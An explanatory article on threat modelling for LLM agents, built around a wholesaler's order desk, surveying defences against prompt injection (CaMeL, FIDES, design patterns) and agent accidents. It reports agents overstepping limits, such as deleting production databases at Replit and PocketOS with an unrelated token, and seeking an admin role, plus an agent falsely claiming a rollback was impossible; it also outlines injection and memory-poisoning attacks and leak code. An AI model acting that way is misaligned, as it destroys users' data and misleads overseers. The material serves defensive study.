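| List of tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | 92 of 92 |
| List of exact tools and values | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | 71 of 92 |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 82 of 92 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 47 of 92 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | No figure |

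The researchers wrote the exact list from the benchmark's own solutions, which nobody has for real work. In the last three rows, a model (here Claude Sonnet 5) decides what the task needs, either by writing a policy in advance or by judging each call. These limits are guesses that can be too loose or too tight. AC4A blocked something necessary in almost half the tasks. The order desk's address check doesn't depend on a guess, because the right address is always the sender's.

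Auto mode's high figure also qualifies its good results against injection. Anthropic designed the mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it lets many unneeded calls through. Some test calls also never reached the classifier, because the agent did not always make the call the researchers asked for.

Agents can also take more access than they need when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Most of them chose a more powerful one at least some of the time, and the rate rose substantially after a weaker tool had failed. The overall rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked for read-only access to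 billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it.

If a team cannot restrict an agent's tools, it can sometimes limit what those tools can access. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent can then keep powerful tools, while anyone who steals the credentials gains little.

### Approval requests that people wave through

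Requiring human approval lets an agent keep its tools, but it limits damage only if people refuse the dangerous calls. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

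Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the commands still got through.

Other studies have found similar but less extreme results. In an exploratory analysis, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, depending on the permission system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports,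 users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

Reviewers may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but 3% of its requests to take single actions, although they may reject a plan because they want something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking each request to the agent's earlier actions so that the reviewer can see their combined effect.

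A clerk who had to approve every reply at 1,000 messages a day would soon stop reading them, so the 50-euro threshold reserves the clerk's attention for larger refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of safeguard to a lock with two keys held by different people, which no single deception can open. For the clerk to hold a separate key, the approval screen should show the customer's original email and the order from the database, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any summary it writes.

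The refunds that need approval remain inside the blast radius because a clerk can make a mistake. If a clerk has a 90% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, an attacker who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²⁰). Only a limit enforced in code, such as capping the refund at the order's price, is absolute.

### Memory that connects separate runs

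The limits on the order desk agent assume that each email starts a new run and that nothing carries over from earlier runs. Notes shared between all customers would break that assumption. An attacker's email could make the agent save the note "our bank details have changed, please pay into this account". The address check would still work, but the next thousand customers might each receive the attacker's account number from the wholesaler's real address.

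Data can also leak in the other direction. An attacker might use a note to make the agent save every customer's address and latest order. When the attacker writes again a week later, the agent includes the whole collection in an ordinary reply. The attacker then has the data of everyone who wrote that week, even though each run opened only one record and each reply went only to its sender.

The analyst therefore has to include every later run that could read a note in the original email's blast radius. Separate notes for each customer would restore the limits in the table, and an expiry date would restrict how long a bad note lasts, as it does for Google's credentials. After an incident, the wholesaler would need to delete the bad note and check any notes the agent wrote while that note was in its prompt.

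### Advice that no permission limits

A customer asks whether a glass teapot with a hairline crack is safe for boiling water, and the agent replies that it is. The customer may then be badly burned, even though the agent only read one record and sent one permitted email to the right person. A chatbot with no tools could give the same answer.

If the analyst counts the customer among the things the model can affect, the blast radius includes everything a customer might do on the model's advice, and no credential or allow list limits that. For high-impact advice, Microsoft recommends signals of uncertainty and guardrails against overreliance, which make harm less likely but don't limit how much can occur.

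The wholesaler could send safety questions to a clerk, but something has to recognize them first, probably another model. Each question that model misses may get a dangerous answer, so its failure rate matters a great deal. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. For the order desk, that could mean an agent that handles orders and refunds and leaves questions about cracked glass to the staff.

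## Guarantees that do not depend on the model

The order desk's address check guarantees that a reply goes only to the sender, whatever the model writes. No permission setting can guarantee that the agent is right about a cracked teapot. Microsoft contrasts limiting the blast radius with "enforcing perfect behavior", but the address check limits damage by enforcing the behavior of the tool code rather than the model.

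Suppose the wholesaler wants to promise that the agent handles every message correctly. That promise holds only if the model's output is right for every possible message, and nobody can show that for an LLM that reads free text. Suppose instead that the wholesaler promises never to mail one customer's record to another customer. This promise holds as long as the tool code never mails a record to the wrong person, whatever the model outputs. A reviewer can check that by reading the tool code, even if the model is badly trained or under an attacker's control.

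So the wholesaler can keep its guarantee about records even if it loses the guarantee of correct handling. It would lose both only if the model were the only control on what an email could cause, as in the desk's first version, which had four unrestricted tools.

Guarantees like the one about records cover only actions that code can recognize, so they can't ensure that the system never pays a false claim. They also need to be reported with the share of ordinary work the system still completes, because a system could avoid leaking records by doing no work at all.

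The wholesaler could write a single address check for all its customers, but for a general assistant, a person or a system has to work out new limits for each request.

### CaMeL at the order desk

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides this work between two language models and an ordinary program. The use of two models follows a 2023 proposal by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

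Suppose a member of staff types, "Answer the next message. If the customer reports broken goods, refund them." A planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

```
mail   = read_mail()
record = read_record(mail.sender)
claim  = ask_reader("Which order, and how many broken items?", mail.text)
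if claim.broken > 0:
    amount = claim.broken * record.unit_price
    issue_refund(claim.order, amount)
    send_mail(record.address, "We have refunded your broken items.")
else:
    send_mail(record.address, record.order_status)
```

A second model, the reader, answers the question in the third line. It receives the email but has no tools, and must return an order number and a count.

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which, so it records that `amount` comes from both the email and the record. Before each tool call, it runs the wholesaler's policy for that tool, a short function that takes the values and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

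Suppose the email about the broken cups also contains a paragraph telling the model to collect every customer's record and send them all to a stranger. The planner never reads that paragraph. The reader does, and may be completely misled, but the plan has no line that opens a second record, and nothing the reader returns can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as tool calls staying within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

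The policies apply to values. If the staff member had asked for the order status to go to "the address in the message", that address would be tagged as coming from the email, and the policy for sending mail could block it.

Refunds are harder because the amount depends on how many cups the customer claims are broken. A policy that keeps strangers' text out of payments would block every such refund, so the wholesaler has to let the number through and rely on the 50-euro cap. The email also determines whether the refund branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because both branches were already in the plan.

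A system that always does the same job hardly needs the planning model, since a programmer could write the code once. The planner is more useful in an assistant whose user keeps asking for new things.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, first with CaMeL's policies off and then with them on. With the policies off, only the split between planner and reader protected the agent.

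| Model | Policies | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

(The totals differ because some runs did not finish.)

The policies stopped the last few attacks and nearly halved the completed work. Few attacks were left to stop because, in 97 of the benchmark's 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains the tool calls the attack needs. The order desk resembles those 47 because its plan includes a payment and an outgoing email, so the wholesaler would depend on its policies far more than the table suggests.

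Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection and 0.2% with CaMeL, even without policies. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, possibly because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, according to the researchers.

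On the full benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

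By the rule of three, no successes in 629 attempts would only put the true rate below about 0.5%, and only for similar attacks. *The Same Zero* (2026) shows how such a result can mislead. A defense that only strengthened the prompt let through none of the attacks in the researchers' own test, but 1.9% of those on AgentDojo. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its code has no path from the email to a new tool call.

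That restriction also causes most task failures, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, because the planner must commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a customer writes "same problem as last week", an ordinary agent can look up last week's message, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already includes that step. Stronger models are better at anticipating such steps. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even a better planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

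### Six patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs in Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues' *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defenses rely on current language models, so they give up some generality in their designs.

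| Pattern | At the order desk | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks STATUS, REFUND or CLERK. Code does the rest, and the model never sees the result. | Which of these the model picks |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the email. | The values in the calls and the text of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each of the week's emails and answers yes or no to "Did anything arrive broken?" Code counts the answers. | The answer for that email |
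| Dual LLM | The planner refers to the email by a variable name, and a model without tools reads it. | What the variable contains |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL. | Values, and which branch runs |
| Context minimization | The model turns the email into a database query. The system deletes the email before the model writes its reply. | The query |

For this wholesaler, the action selector may be the best choice. The model would turn "where are my cups?" into STATUS and an order number, which customers disliked doing themselves, and the old program would handle the rest. Most of the parser's threat table would then be true again without changes, including "the program knows two requests". The desk would lose its free-form replies, and someone would have to define a separate request for broken goods, with its own cap.

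An injection can still cause harm when an assistant follows a fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In their email assistant example, an attacker could hide private data in a permitted reply using invisible characters.

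### FIDES and its two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers that lets the planner work step by step. FIDES uses information-flow control, a long-established technique that labels data and restricts where labelled data may go.

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part can be as simple as "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list everyone who might have written the data. The confidentiality part lists everyone who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, it takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. At the order desk, Ms. Miller and the staff may read her record, but only the staff may read the note "suspected fraud". Only the staff may therefore read a text that draws on both.

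Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential tool call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Together they would stop an email from triggering a leak. The confidentiality policy alone would not prevent an injection, but it would keep the fraud note out of Ms. Miller's inbox even if the injection succeeded.

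FIDES replaces the email's text with a variable name before the planner sees it. If the planner read the email directly, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block most of its work. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or query an isolated model about it and store the answer in another variable. It can also read a variable's contents, but what it writes afterwards then gets the stricter label.

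As a compromise, when a decision depends on the email, the planner can query the isolated model about whether the customer reports damage and have the software restrict the answer to yes or no. One bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on the answer, although it can still be false.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without policies. With policies, none succeeded against either system, after the researchers excluded cases they believed the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The figures below show the share of ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack.

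| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES restores some of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely block anything and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

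The formal guarantee behind FIDES, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the desk sends every customer with a fraud note to a clerk and answers everyone else at once. Ms. Miller sees no text from the note, but she can guess from the delay that it exists. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this because it requires that secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive for practical agents, and at the order desk it would defeat the purpose of the fraud note.

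Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The post dismisses defensive prompts and hand-written allow lists as nondeterministic, which is wrong about allow lists if ordinary code enforces them, as it does at the order desk. Another Microsoft post, *Information-flow control*, describes the technique as "a deterministic security system". Microsoft also advises designers to expect failures from the model, which is nondeterministic.

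### Gaps in the machinery

These guarantees are only as good as the code that enforces them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treats untrusted text as trusted once a plan inserts it into a longer string, which any plan that writes "Dear [name]" might do. They also describe a subtler leak, which at the order desk could look like this:

```
leak = True
tmp  = True
if record.suspected_fraud: tmp = False
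if tmp: leak = False
if leak: send_mail(record.address, "Hello")
```

If the customer is under suspicion, `tmp` becomes false and the interpreter tags it as secret. The next line then doesn't run, so `leak` stays true and untagged. The mail goes out and reveals the suspicion. If there is no suspicion, `leak` becomes false and no mail goes out. A customer cannot create such a plan by sending an email, so this leak matters mainly if the planner is compromised.

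To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Their proof allows for random model outputs, whereas the proof for FIDES treats the model as deterministic. Their test agent, Randori, tests its plan on made-up data before running it on the real account. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with policies on. Part of the gain comes from a command that marks a particular piece of untrusted text as acceptable. The plan must include this command before any untrusted text arrives, and a reviewer can find it, but each use is an exception to the guarantee.

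Another gap appears when agents give each other instructions. Suppose the wholesaler adds an accounts agent, and the desk agent writes to it, "Process this claim," followed by the reader's summary of the email. Although both agents run CaMeL, the accounts agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the stranger's words as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents and a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database made the last agent also email the summary to an outside address. They proved more generally that a system lacks control-flow integrity, even when every agent in it has that property, if one agent can call another, any tool returns untrusted data, and users may ask for ordinary combinations of steps.

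Much like a parameterized query, their fix puts the instruction in one field and the untrusted values in another. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this fix, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The proof applies to agents arranged in a tree, and they leave shared memory and conversations between agents of equal rank to future work.

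*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The planner writes all its loops and branches before it sees the screen. Nikolaou and colleagues, who also build on CaMeL, check the plan before it runs. Their software converts the plan into a finite set of states, searches every path for violations, and returns any it finds to the planner for repair. Because it allows for any number of passes through a loop, it may reject some safe plans. This method can enforce a rule such as "every message is answered or passed to a clerk", which CaMeL's policies can't express because they check one call at a time. A desk that does nothing would break that rule, but the rule doesn't check whether replies make sense.

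### Wrong answers, bad plans and faulty policies

None of these systems guarantees that the answer is true. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could cause the isolated model to produce an empty summary, and their default policy would let the summary through. Similarly, a customer's text at the order desk could change the count of broken cups while every tag stayed correct.

These guarantees also do not make the plan sensible. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner read the amounts but not the descriptions, which were in variables it never opened. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The planner broke no policy, and the benchmark counted this as a success, but the planner had ignored the evidence most likely to explain the payment.

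The policy itself can be wrong. *The Same Zero* describes a gate that checked the destination of outgoing data by looking at fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's mail tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate checked the wrong fields. A reviewer can find this ordinary programming mistake by comparing the two lists of names, without running a model.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to obey a document. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever the file contained. Although the plan came entirely from the trusted request, it let whoever had written the file control what the agent did.

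Randori's only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs came from a similar task, in which the agent had to follow the payment instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without the command that accepts untrusted text, Randori blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked an honest bill. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation had the same kind of failure and classified it as outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. They consider such cases a limit of the technique, because only the meaning of the text distinguishes an honest bill from a false one.

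Step 3 of Microsoft's argument, that no designer can guarantee the model will behave correctly, therefore holds only for the content of the model's output. It doesn't apply to the form of the output, since software can force an answer to be yes or no, or to the system around the model. The phrase "rather than enforcing perfect behavior" describes step 4 poorly, because the limits that step recommends work by enforcing some behavior perfectly. In the threat table, the wholesaler can again cite the code for the entry "no customer receives another customer's record". For "the agent refunds the right number of cups", it can cite only tests, though the code ensures that a wrong refund won't exceed 50 euros.

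## Harm without an attacker

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. If a customer honestly reports that half the cups in a set broke and the agent refunds the whole set, the money is lost just as if the customer had lied. Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper covered such accidents by counting any harmful event as a threat, "malicious or otherwise". But their checklist pointed teams toward attackers, because it included threats like identity spoofing that, unlike data leaks, rarely happen by accident. In 2026, Microsoft wrote that threat modeling "has always focused on motivated adversaries" and presented accidents as a concern that AI systems add.

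### Threats and hazards

Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft or medical pumps start from the harm, which they call a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A pump set to ten times the right dose is a hazard, and the loss follows if a patient is connected to it. At the order desk, one hazard is a pending payment that the wholesaler doesn't owe. The loss follows if no clerk cancels it in time.

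A threat is an event, and analysts usually imagine someone behind it, whereas a hazard is a condition described without specifying its cause. The wrong payment may be waiting because of a prompt injection, because the model misread "half", or because a clerk typed the wrong amount. An analyst who starts from hazards looks for every way the desk could get into that state, including those where nobody intended harm, instead of asking who might cause the payment and how to stop them.

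### Too much trust

Microsoft's list of assets for AI systems includes users' trust in the system's output, and its short version for engineers adds the correctness of responses. Microsoft says teams often under-protect these abstract assets even though failures involving them do the most lasting damage, but it offers no evidence that this damage lasts longest.

Trust is an odd asset because users can have too much of it. Microsoft describes three common patterns of accidental misuse, all of which could occur at the order desk:

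- Overestimation: users think the system is more capable or accurate than it is. A customer takes the agent's opinion on a cracked teapot for an expert's.
- Unintended use: users apply the output outside its purpose, or assume safeguards that don't exist. The wholesaler's buyer uses the agent's refund totals to decide which supplier sends fragile goods, although nobody checked the agent's counts.
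- Overreliance: users accept wrong or incomplete output. A customer receives 15 euros instead of 20 and assumes the agent did the sum correctly.

So the wholesaler should protect the match between how much people trust the agent and how often it is right. Making the replies sound more confident would worsen that match by increasing trust. Microsoft says overreliance typically arises because the system's design makes errors hard to spot, and the wholesaler can change that design. For example, if the agent writes "We have refunded 3 cups at 5 euros each" instead of "We have refunded your broken items", the customer can notice that a cup is missing from the refund.

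The short version lists overreliance as a risk but tells engineers to map misuse "based on adversarial intent". A team that followed this literally would list correctness as an asset but would not list any accidents that could compromise it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He is the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

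Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr's account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Either way, the instruction was only text in a prompt, and Lemkin found no way to make Replit's software enforce a freeze.

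The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both development and production, which Lemkin hadn't realized. After the deletion, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback included "any database changes", but SaaStr reported that the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it. If he had kept believing it, he would have permanently lost recoverable data through overreliance on the agent.

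Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Of these changes, only the separation would have stopped this deletion. Replit's documentation now says the agent cannot modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, structural changes to the development database, including deleted columns and tables, are also applied to the production database, so an agent's mistake could still affect live data if the user publishes without checking.

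### A better documented case

Most of the evidence about Replit comes from Lemkin's own posts. A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is a better case to learn from because the customer and the hosting company both described it, and their accounts report the same command.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gives the customer's side. His coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The call took nine seconds and removed the production database. Live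 Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, because the volume's newer backups had disappeared with it. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reports in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

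Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Even the narrower tokens he describes only limit access to a workspace, project or environment, and can't be restricted to an operation such as editing domains.

Crane also complains that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Abdelwahab, that interface lacked a safeguard that the company's dashboard already had. People had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but a deletion made through the programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April. By 1 May, Railway had announced the same 48 hours for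 both in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Crane also published the agent's written "confession", listing the rules it had broken. Like any model's account of itself, the confession doesn't establish why the agent acted. The token's permissions and the lack of an undo are much firmer evidence, and an analyst could have found both before the agent ran. The method for working out a blast radius still applies here, because the token could delete the volume no matter who used it.

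Such reports have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

### Package names that don't exist

Programmers usually install some of their code as packages, ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that nobody has published. This is normally harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right name.

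But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion installs the attacker's code, although the attacker has never contacted the programmer or altered the model. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

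In a 2025 study of the problem, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models named invented packages. In total, they found 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names they gave against the live registries in November 2026. The rates of invented names ran from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open-weight model was no longer an outlier, at 4.80%. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who manages to register one of them could reach users of several providers.

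Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates and 127 shared names, partly because they miscounted some correct code. A Python package can have a different name from the one used to load it (programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`). The models may have seen the questions in training, which would lower the revised rates. The tests also excluded models newer than March 2026 and agents that can look up package names.

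Attackers seem to use few of these names so far. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for those six months. People registered about 1% of both the published names (1 of 104) and the others (24 of 2,178), but the comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise to less than about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

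A team that handles accidents and attacks separately could easily miss this problem, because the danger exists only when the two combine. The people responsible for reliability would see an invented name as a failed installation that wastes a minute, while those responsible for security would see no flaw in the program and no break-in.

It also affects the choice of safeguard. Checking that a package exists fully solves the accidental version but doesn't stop an attack, because the attacker's package does exist. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model's output as the model writes. If such a monitor relies on the registry's list, a malicious package passes as soon as the attacker publishes it. A list of packages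 the company has approved doesn't have this weakness.

The order desk could have a similar problem. Suppose the agent tells customers to fill in a returns form at a plausible web address that doesn't exist. For months, customers get an error page and write back to the order desk. Then a stranger registers the address, puts up a form and collects customers' bank details. Code that removes every link from the agent's messages except those to the wholesaler's own site would prevent both the nuisance and the theft.

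### Whether accidents belong in a threat model

The main argument for including accidents is that the same safeguards often work for both. A token that could only edit domains would have stopped Crane's agent, and it would equally have stopped a thief who found the file. The car rental companies would have had the same Saturday either way. The overlap is only partial, though:

| Safeguard | Against an agent's mistake | Against an attacker |
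|---|---|---|
| Token limited to one operation | Blocks the deletion | Blocks the deletion |
| 48 hours to undo | Works if someone notices | Works if someone notices, but the attacker may hide the deletion and can still copy the data |
| "Type DELETE to confirm" | Stops a person's slip, but an agent can type it too | No help |
| Tests on ordinary tasks | Give a fair estimate of how often it will happen | Say little, because the attacker looks for the cases that fail |

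The last row matters most for the analysis. The difference between an accident and an attack may not matter to the harmed customer, but an analyst who ignores it might accept a failure because ordinary messages rarely trigger it, even though an attacker can cause it at will.

There is also a case for keeping accidents out of the threat model. STRIDE works in a meeting because it gives a finite list of questions, but nobody can list every way an agent might be wrong. Some accidents also require expertise that security engineers lack, such as knowing whether advice about cracked glass is safe. Microsoft points out that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, so the agent might refund fluent writers more readily than customers who struggle with the language. Tokens and allow lists don't correct this. Finding it requires writing matched pairs of claims, running enough of them to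 separate bias from chance, and deciding what difference is acceptable.

These reasons justify bringing in other people, but not leaving the rows out. While working on the threat model, the agent's designers are also deciding which questions it answers and which tools it has. The wholesaler can add a row for biased refunds, name someone to test for them, and let that person choose the method. For accidents that end in a tool call, such as a deletion or a payment, the security engineers already have the diagram and the list of permissions, so having another team start again would be wasteful.

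### STPA and one refund

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, also addresses the objection that the list of possible accidents is endless. It treats a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for accidents that can occur even when each part works as designed. Railway's interface, for example, worked as designed when it accepted a valid token and carried out the deletion. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how STPA reasons from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that prevent them.

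An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities to check for every command: not giving it causes a hazard, giving it causes a hazard, it is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for too long or too short a time.

Suppose a customer bought eight cups at 5 euros each and four arrived broken, so the wholesaler owes 20 euros. The possible losses are money paid out wrongly and a customer left without money they are owed. Two hazards lead to them:

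- H1: a payment that the wholesaler doesn't owe is waiting to go out.
- H2: a customer has a valid claim and nobody is dealing with it.

The command is "issue refund". The analyst also includes the one-day hold that the tool code places on each payment, which gives a clerk time to cancel it.

| Possibility | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent issues no refund after a valid claim. It asks for a photograph, and the customer never sees the request. | H2 | Code sends any claim to a clerk if it is still open after two days. |
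| Present | The agent refunds 40 euros when only four cups are broken. | H1 | The reply states the number of cups, and a clerk compares it with the claim during the hold. |
| Wrong time or order | The agent refunds 20 euros after a clerk has already sent new cups. | H1 | Staff record a replacement before they ship it, and code refuses a refund on that order. |
| Wrong duration | The hold on a Saturday payment ends on Sunday, when no clerk is at work. | H1 | The hold counts working days only. |

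*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a standard form for such entries: the source, type, command, context and hazard. For the excessive refund, that would be "the agent (source) provides (type) a refund of 40 euros (command) when four of eight cups are broken (context), which leads to H1". The entry is the same whether the model misread "half" or an attacker's text changed the amount. In the next step, the analyst writes down scenarios that could cause the action, which can include an attack. When *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, the hazards included a model call that nobody logged and a tampered description that steered the analysis.

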